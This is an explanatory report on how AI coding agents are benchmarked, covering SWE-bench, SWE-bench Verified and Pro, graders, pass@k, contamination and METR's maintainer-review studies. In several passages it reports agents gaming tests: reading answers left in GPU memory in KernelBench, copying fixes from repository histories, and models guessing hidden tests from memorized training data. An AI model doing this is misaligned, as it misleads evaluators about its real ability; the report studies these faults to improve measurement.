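# Measuring whether AI agents are improving at real work: SWE-bench, Replit's ViBench, METR and Anthropic

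## What a test of an AI agent consists of

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser, until it finishes a task or stops. An agent can open a code repository, look for a bug, change several files, run the program and try again, whereas a chatbot answers a question. Companies now give agents work that they would otherwise pay engineers to do, and they want to know whether each new agent does it better than the last.

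The usual test of an AI agent is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the attempts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools, over many turns and with feedback, to solve complex problems such as debugging software. Consistent methods are only beginning to emerge, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026.

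*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns bug reports and feature requests from popular open-source Python projects into tasks, and grades each solution with the project's own tests. In *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Replit and its partners, agents build or extend whole web applications from a description of what the user wants. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposes rating agents by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long the task takes people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evaluates its own agents and tracks how much of its research they carry out.

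### One trial from start to finish

A task is one test item, consisting of a starting state, instructions and a criterion for success. A trial is one attempt by an agent at a task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which revises a harder successor to SWE-bench, describes a task from vuls, an open-source program that scans computers for security holes. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac.

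The harness is the infrastructure that sets up tasks, runs the agent, records what it does and grades the result. It begins the trial by starting a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the vuls code as it stood before the project's developers added the feature. The container can connect only to the model, because an agent with wider network access could copy the finished feature from the public repository. The agent then receives instructions containing a statement of the problem, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces.

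A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and carries out its tool calls. The scaffold sends the model the instructions, and the model replies with, for example, a command to search the code. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model replies again. This continues until the model stops or reaches the time limit, which is 50 minutes in this benchmark. The full record of outputs, tool calls and results is called the transcript.

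Success usually depends on the state that the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For vuls, the harness saves the agent's changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the container and runs tests that the agent never saw. The trial is a success if all the tests pass, both those that failed before the feature existed and those that already passed.

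The fresh copies matter because anything left over from earlier work can help or hinder an agent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors. Its harness failed to clear the correct answers from the processor's memory, so an agent's program could read them there.

### Whose score it is

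Published scores tend to carry the name of a model, although what took the test was a model inside a scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, shows how much this can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on the same games. With a plain scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%. With a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting, for about two thirds of the money. (Many researchers call the scaffold an "agent harness", or just a harness, which invites confusion with the infrastructure that runs the test.)

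Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold affects results on coding tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro when they used the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

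Controlled comparisons have produced smaller gaps. Dan and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds each, and the gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Those models already solved most of the tasks, however, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points, only the largest of which could be distinguished from chance. But the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

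How much the scaffold affects the ranking of models seems to depend a good deal on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one in which agents reproduce published research, with wide margins of error. The thesis of Zhang and colleagues therefore looks too strong as a general rule for code. Their demand that evaluators name the scaffold is still justified, because nobody knows beforehand which benchmarks are sensitive to it.

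### Graders and their errors

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. The hidden tests for vuls are a program. Graders of this kind are fast, cost very little per trial and normally give the same result for the same work. However, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a grader's agreement with itself is no evidence that it measures the right thing. Programs are also typically rigid graders. They check only what their writers thought of checking, in the form the writers expected, so they may fail a good solution that takes another form.

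A language model can grade work that no fixed test can handle, such as a written report, usually against a list of criteria. It costs more to run than a test program and may give the same work different marks each time. Its reliability also varies widely. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in healthcare and finance, cites research in which strong model judges matched the level of agreement between human raters, though that research covered open-ended conversation. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building web applications that is separate from ViBench, pairs of evaluators agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of individual steps. At the low end of that range, an agent's score depends heavily on which evaluator grades it.

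Developers still check model graders against human experts, though experts are slow and expensive, get tired, and disagree with one another. Blind comparison removes at least one source of bias. In GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which.

Any grader can mistakenly reject good work or accept bad work. The tests for the vuls task originally rejected good work. One hidden test presents an application, Sample.app, whose name the program cannot read, and expects the answer "Sample". The original instructions didn't mention dropping the ".app" ending, so two agents that followed them reported "Sample.app" and failed. After engineers added the missing detail, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Dan and colleagues describe a task whose tests could accept bad work. The agent had to write a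 cache, which stores data that a program will need again. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stored nothing could pass.

Zhu and colleagues say that a benchmark should have outcome validity, meaning that its grades correctly show whether the agent did each task. It should also have task validity, meaning that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, did not meet this second requirement. Some of its requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

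A grader's wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances generally do not cancel out. Suppose that a grader rejects 10% of good solutions and accepts 10% of bad ones. An agent that truly solves 90% of the tasks then scores 82% (81 points from good solutions that pass and 1 from bad ones), while an agent that truly solves 20% scores 26%. The measured gap is 56 points instead of 70, because the stronger agent has more good solutions to be wrongly rejected and the weaker agent has more bad ones to be wrongly accepted.

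### One attempt or many

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves on the first attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so its pass@3 is about 98%. Its pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Pass@k suits work in which somebody can easily pick the one good result out of several. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where handling one customer's refund correctly doesn't help another customer whose refund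 went wrong.

In practice nobody knows the true chance of success, and evaluators estimate it from repeated trials. If an agent has succeeded in c of n trials at a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Both formulas consider every way of drawing k trials from the n. The first gives the share of draws that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Evaluators then average over the tasks. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), both formulas apply only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones, which is another reason to start every trial from a clean environment.

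An agent with an average pass@1 of 75% over a benchmark may have a 75% chance of solving each task, or it may always solve the same three quarters of the tasks and never the rest. In the second case, its pass@3 and pass^3 are also 75%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. The model Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 17.60% in all 20 trials (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If its chance had been 58.31% on every task, it would almost never have solved a task in all 20 trials, so its successes must fall largely on the same tasks each time.

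### What a score can be held against

A human baseline is the measured time or success of people, usually skilled ones, on the same task. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize instead tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so the standard is somewhat stricter than "the average person".

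A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly every solvable task, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Shortly before that point, a large improvement in an agent may already add only a point or two to its score, because few unsolved tasks remain and those are the hardest.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. CAISI distinguishes it from cases where an agent finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. Cutting the network connection prevents agents from looking up answers but does not prevent contamination. To address contamination, Jimenez and colleagues proposed using bug reports written after the model's training ended.

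### Work that a program can grade

Jimenez and colleagues noted that benchmark tasks must be too hard for existing models but have solutions that are easy to verify. Bugs with ready-made tests meet both requirements, which is much of their appeal. Much paid work doesn't, because someone has to find out what the client wants, decide what can be left undone and deliver something that colleagues can maintain. METR acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that automatic scoring tends to make its own tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for judgement.

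*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted agent benchmarks by occupation and skill and found that they mostly test work outside the areas where most labour and economic value lie. To address this mismatch, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) takes its tasks from real freelance projects. Evaluators usually have no inexpensive, exact way to grade such tasks. In *DAYJOB*, where agents produce work such as credit memos and appeal letters, a model enters the working environment to judge it.

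Even within software, code can pass its tests without being fit for use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood, because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or poor overall quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents perform in real projects.

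## SWE-bench: repairing real bugs from open-source projects

Every task in SWE-bench is based on finished work from GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss it in public. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature opens an issue, a written report to the project. A developer with a solution opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Developers often add tests along with a fix, so a merged pull request can supply a problem, a solution that the project accepted and a way to check other solutions.

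### From pull request to task

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 projects from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, among them Django (for building websites), matplotlib (for drawing charts), sympy (for algebra) and astropy (for astronomy). They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. The 12 projects had about 93,000 pull requests. The team kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

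They then ran each candidate's tests without the developers' fix and again with it. They dropped any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, and any that would not install or run. They also tried to drop candidates whose tests called a function that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess the new function's name. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix. The average codebase has about 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files, not counting tests. The agent does not receive the developers' solution or the tests that came with it. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The developers' patches usually changed a single function, and the median patch changed about 15 lines. The mean was higher, at 33 lines,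 because a few patches were enormous.

### What counts as resolved

As in the vuls task, the harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the old code and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test in both sets passes. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

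The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so often a single test checks whether the bug itself was fixed.

Patches can fail in very different ways. Jimenez and colleagues sorted by outcome 1,078 patches that Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote when given the right files to edit. Of these, 110 resolved the task. Another 26 fixed the bug but broke something else, and 35 passed only some of the fail-to-pass tests. A further 471 changed no test results, and 436 left the bug in place and broke working code.

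An agent with a terminal could also look up the answer, because a code repository includes its own history, which may contain the developers' fix. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that Epoch AI runs the benchmark with all history later than the issue deleted. Epoch AI also instructs models not to change the tests. A model that renamed a method and updated the visible tests to match might write sound code but still fail, because the hidden tests would call the method by its old name.

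### One task worked through

The task astropy-14365 concerns QDP files, plain-text tables of data that people often write by hand. A QDP file can contain commands such as "READ SERR 1 2", which marks two columns as having error values. The original QDP program accepts commands in upper or lower case, but astropy accepted only upper case. A user opened an issue with a tiny file containing the command in lower case, showed that astropy stopped with the message "Unrecognized QDP line", and asked the project to drop the upper-case requirement.

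Astropy recognises commands by comparing each line of the file with a pattern. The developers changed two lines of code. One change made the comparison ignore case. The other, which the issue doesn't mention, made astropy accept "no" as well as "NO" where a value is missing.

Claude 2 edited the right file and replaced the capitals in the pattern for commands with lowercase letters. With that patch, astropy would recognise "read serr 1 2" but no longer "READ SERR 1 2", which had worked before. The patch failed the task's one fail-to-pass test and some of its eight pass-to-pass tests, so the task counted as unresolved. Claude 2 could not run code. An agent with a terminal could have run astropy's existing tests and seen that it had broken some of them.

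Some tasks are much easier. In xarray-5131, a user complained of a stray space at the end of a line of output. SWE-Llama, a model the team trained for this kind of work, deleted the space, exactly as the developers had, and passed all 26 tests. Both tasks count equally toward the score.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user notices that a function ignores its "copy" option and asks whether he is missing something. To pass the hidden test, a solution must issue a warning that the option is being phased out, using the developers' exact wording, including the version numbers. The developers agreed on this wording in a discussion that the agent never sees.

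To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI concedes that such a strict rule probably removed some sound tasks too.

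OpenAI and the original team released 500 of the surviving tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. A typical task is a report that sympy crashes on a particular algebraic expression, and the new test checks that sympy now handles it.

The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and only 45 at more than an hour, including three at more than four hours. Tasks with longer estimates tended to have larger fixes, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Denain (2025). The projects' own developers changed an average of 5 lines in the shortest group, 14 in the middle group and 50 in tasks of one to four hours.

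These estimates are guesses and may be too low. METR asked engineers to fix six of the tasks, and the four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and an engineer who is new to a codebase will need longer than one who knows it. But even if the true times are several times the estimates, most of the tasks would take a morning at most.

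The screening shifted the benchmark toward smaller jobs. About 22% of tasks in the original benchmark were estimated to take an hour or more, which comes to some 377 of the 1,699 that the developers examined. OpenAI included as many of these long tasks as it could and ended up with 45. If no other long tasks passed the screening, the pass rate was about 12% for long tasks and 37% for shorter ones. A likely reason is that a larger job is harder to describe fully in an issue and leaves more room for good solutions that the tests reject.

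The tasks are narrow in other ways. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as new features and 4% as restructuring of existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In the first published result, from October 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search chose files that shared words with the issue, and Claude 2 had one attempt at writing a patch from them, rather than working as an agent. In almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed editing when it could return up to 27,000 tokens of text. But Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the tasks when the researchers supplied the right files, so finding them was not the main obstacle. When the researchers cut those files down to the lines around the necessary edits, it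 resolved 5.9%.

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified. GPT-4o's Verified score is not directly comparable with the 20% or with Claude 2's score. GPT-4o had resolved only 16% of the full benchmark, so the choice of tasks roughly doubled its score. OpenAI argues that success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

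Scores on Verified rose quickly in 2025. Anthropic says they went from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Its Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9% by November 2025, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of scores that mostly come from the models' developers. Scores then seemed to level off. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and contamination.

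After levelling off, scores rose again. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The latest independent results are in *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, a company that tests models, dated 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 resolved 485 of the 500 tasks (97.0%), followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

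The top scores seem too high given the quality of the tasks. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were still faulty, which would limit an agent that simply does good work to roughly 90% to 95%. Seven models in Vals AI's results score 95% or more. Brand and Denain may have counted too many tasks as faulty, since they judged strictly to get an upper limit, or the models may pass some faulty tasks because they have memorized the developers' solutions. Either way, a difference of a point or two between top models is very weak evidence that one is better.

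### Better models or better scaffolds

In the early years, much of the improvement came from scaffolds. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, with an early scaffold that only retrieved files, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. The gaps were smaller but still large in 2025. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. They conclude that a score reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

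One way to isolate the model's effect is to use the same scaffold for every model. The benchmark's creators wrote mini-SWE-agent for this purpose, a simple loop that gives the model a terminal and no other tools. The SWE-bench website has a separate ranking of models that use it, and Vals AI used it for 84 of its 88 results. The table shows some of these results, with tasks grouped by estimated time and the number of tasks in brackets. It leaves out the three tasks estimated at more than four hours, which are too few to draw conclusions from.

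| Model | All tasks (500) | Under 15 min (194) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

OpenAI's models gained 27 points between GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran in nominally the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so better models account for most of the recent progress. The gain was greatest on the longer tasks, where GPT-5 resolved 11 of 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 41. However, according to SWE-bench, versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, because the model issues its commands differently in each. Some of the difference between old and new entries may therefore come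 from the scaffold.

The fixed scaffold also helps check developers' own figures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in Vals AI's test and 80.9% in Anthropic's, while Opus 4.7 scored 82.0% and 87.6%, respectively. A chart that mixes the two kinds of result can show a gain or loss of about five points even when the model hasn't changed. Epoch AI's results have a similar break in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together and scores rose significantly.

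More elaborate scaffolds no longer seem necessary for this kind of work. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the simple loop and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the loop and 85.8% in Claude Code. These results don't prove that the products make the models perform worse, because the agents may have done less work on each task there. The Codex run cost about half as much per task as the loop run, and the Claude Code run cost about a third as much.

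### What the benchmark measures and what it leaves out

SWE-bench is a good test of one ability, finding and repairing a described fault in a large codebase without breaking anything else. The faults are real, the people who wrote the tests were not trying to make a benchmark, and the agent has to work out which few lines out of hundreds of thousands need changing. Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. The benchmark is now saturated, and their inference seems sound for well-known public projects.

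SWE-bench scores are weaker evidence of how well models work on a company's private code. Models have almost certainly trained on the benchmark's 12 projects, so they know their layout and conventions and perhaps some of the fixes. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. Their check doesn't cover models trained since, which may have seen every task in the benchmark.

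Some researchers also object that the tasks are too easy because many issues contain a suggested fix. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often include one and that many projects ask for it. They are right that the tasks are still realistic, but an agent that follows a good suggestion does less of the diagnosis itself.

The larger limits come from how the tasks are built. The team kept only merged pull requests, so each task starts after someone has decided that the problem is worth solving. The benchmark contains no rejected requests or mistaken bug reports, and an agent never has to decide what to build or argue against making a change.

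The agent also doesn't have to deal with an unclear request. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues to make grading fair, since an agent in SWE-bench can't ask questions about a request as an engineer could.

A patch can also pass the tests but fail review. In a task from requests, a library for fetching web pages, SWE-Llama fixed the bug by converting a value with a basic Python function, and its patch passed all the tests. The developers had used their own helper function, which also covers cases the issue doesn't mention. Jimenez and colleagues called the model lucky and thought a human reviewer would probably not have welcomed its patch. When maintainers later reviewed patches that had passed the tests, they rejected many of them.

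SWE-bench does not measure maintenance at all. Jimenez and colleagues saw that developers often tidied the surrounding code while fixing a bug, to prevent later faults, but an agent's score does not rise for doing this or fall for leaving a mess. Every task starts from code that the project's developers wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier patches.

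## Where SWE-bench's tests misjudge code

SWE-bench's tests can fail a fix that works and pass one that the project's maintainers would not merge. Researchers have found many mistakes of both kinds.

### Good patches that fail

Before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts at the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

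In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details of the solution that the issue never mentions. For example, pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this when they built SWE-bench, and OpenAI's reviewers had tried again in 2024.

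In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. For example, one sympy pull request fixed three separate faults in a function. The agent receives the report of only one, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported fault but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's audit gives a rough minimum for the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated. The 59.4% rate among the 138 audited tasks can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests are one reason for failure, so faulty tasks were bound to be more common in that group than in the rest.

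Unfair tests may reject valid patches less often than these figures suggest. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two results are compatible, because a task can have an unfair test while most of the patches that fail it are also wrong for some other reason.

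### Answers that models had already seen

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from Django, require a new option called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added an option of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, which the model could only have learned in training, and included a guess that the hidden tests would check for it.

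OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the developers' solution and let it question each model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. Other models judged how much each answer revealed and, in the worst cases, whether GPT-5 had given the solution away. All three models had memorized some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' change to Django after seeing a short excerpt from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the issue and the developers' patch, including the right line numbers.

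These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but they do not show how many points this added to the models' scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, and a model that can reproduce a patch when prompted for it may not recall it while repairing code. The evidence therefore does not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement.

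Later scores make memorization hard to dismiss. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's results, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. An agent can sometimes guess a name such as get_annotation, and the reviewers may have been too strict, but guessing seems unlikely to explain so many passes.

Epoch AI, which had published Brand and Denain's low estimate of the error rate, labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

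### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark that Dan and colleagues later revised. Its tasks are longer, and many involve adding new features. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation.

Scale AI took some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks from private repositories, which should prevent contamination because models can't learn that code from the public web. The 731 public tasks, which are the ones OpenAI reports scores for, don't have that protection. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, though much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete patch.

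The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

OpenAI reached this estimate by first running an automatic filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Agents built on Codex then investigated each of the 286, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number may be higher.

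Many of the faults are the same as in Verified, such as tests that require a particular implementation and instructions that omit something the tests check. Some instructions point the agent toward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI traces these problems to open-source development, where contributors and maintainers often settle the details in long discussions, so the original issue, the merged code and the tests may not match.

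Other tests in SWE-bench Pro check too little, so an unfinished feature can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%.

A score of 80.3%, or 587 passes, is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, at most 531 passes can come from sound tasks, so at least 56 must come from broken ones. If 249 are broken, at least 105 must. Tests that check too little could account for 30 to 69 of the passes on broken tasks. For the rest, the agent must have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the developers' code or found it somewhere.

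The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty tests alone cannot explain a rise of 57 points, because newer and older models faced the same tests. Newer models may have seen more of the answers, or be better at finding them, but they would have to copy a great deal to produce most of the rise. Agents have probably improved a lot on this kind of task, though we can't tell from the scores how much.

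OpenAI has an interest in these audits because its models compete on both benchmarks. When it gave up on Verified, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had the best score. OpenAI also used its own model's failures to select tasks from Verified and its own agents to investigate SWE-bench Pro.

The main findings still look sound. OpenAI had helped create Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both findings meant admitting its own mistake. It also published examples from Verified that anyone can check against the projects' public code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

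### Patches that pass but aren't ready to merge

METR first compared tests with human judgement in its August 2025 study. It graded patches the way SWE-bench does, with tests from the developers' own pull requests, but used tasks from outside SWE-bench. Fifteen of the 18 tasks came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

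An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

Four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make these four fit to merge, about a third of the average time a maintainer took to do a whole task. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it had not written the original code. With only four such patches, from projects with unusually high standards, the study mainly justifies running a larger one.

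METR ran the larger study on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (which runs tests) reviewed 296 patches written by agents for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR asked the maintainers to treat each patch like any other pull request and either accept it or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written the patch. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also told them to overlook missing tests. This helped the agents, given how the four patches in the earlier study had fared.

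To measure how often maintainers turn down good work, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides each model's result by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the scores from SWE-bench's tests, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points lower. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, but that maintainers would merge their patches on only about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for how strictly they judge human work.

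METR's margins of error for the gap are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be as low as about 55%, which would reduce the average gap to 16 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and been more willing to accept them. But a substantial gap would remain, and METR found one in each of the three projects.

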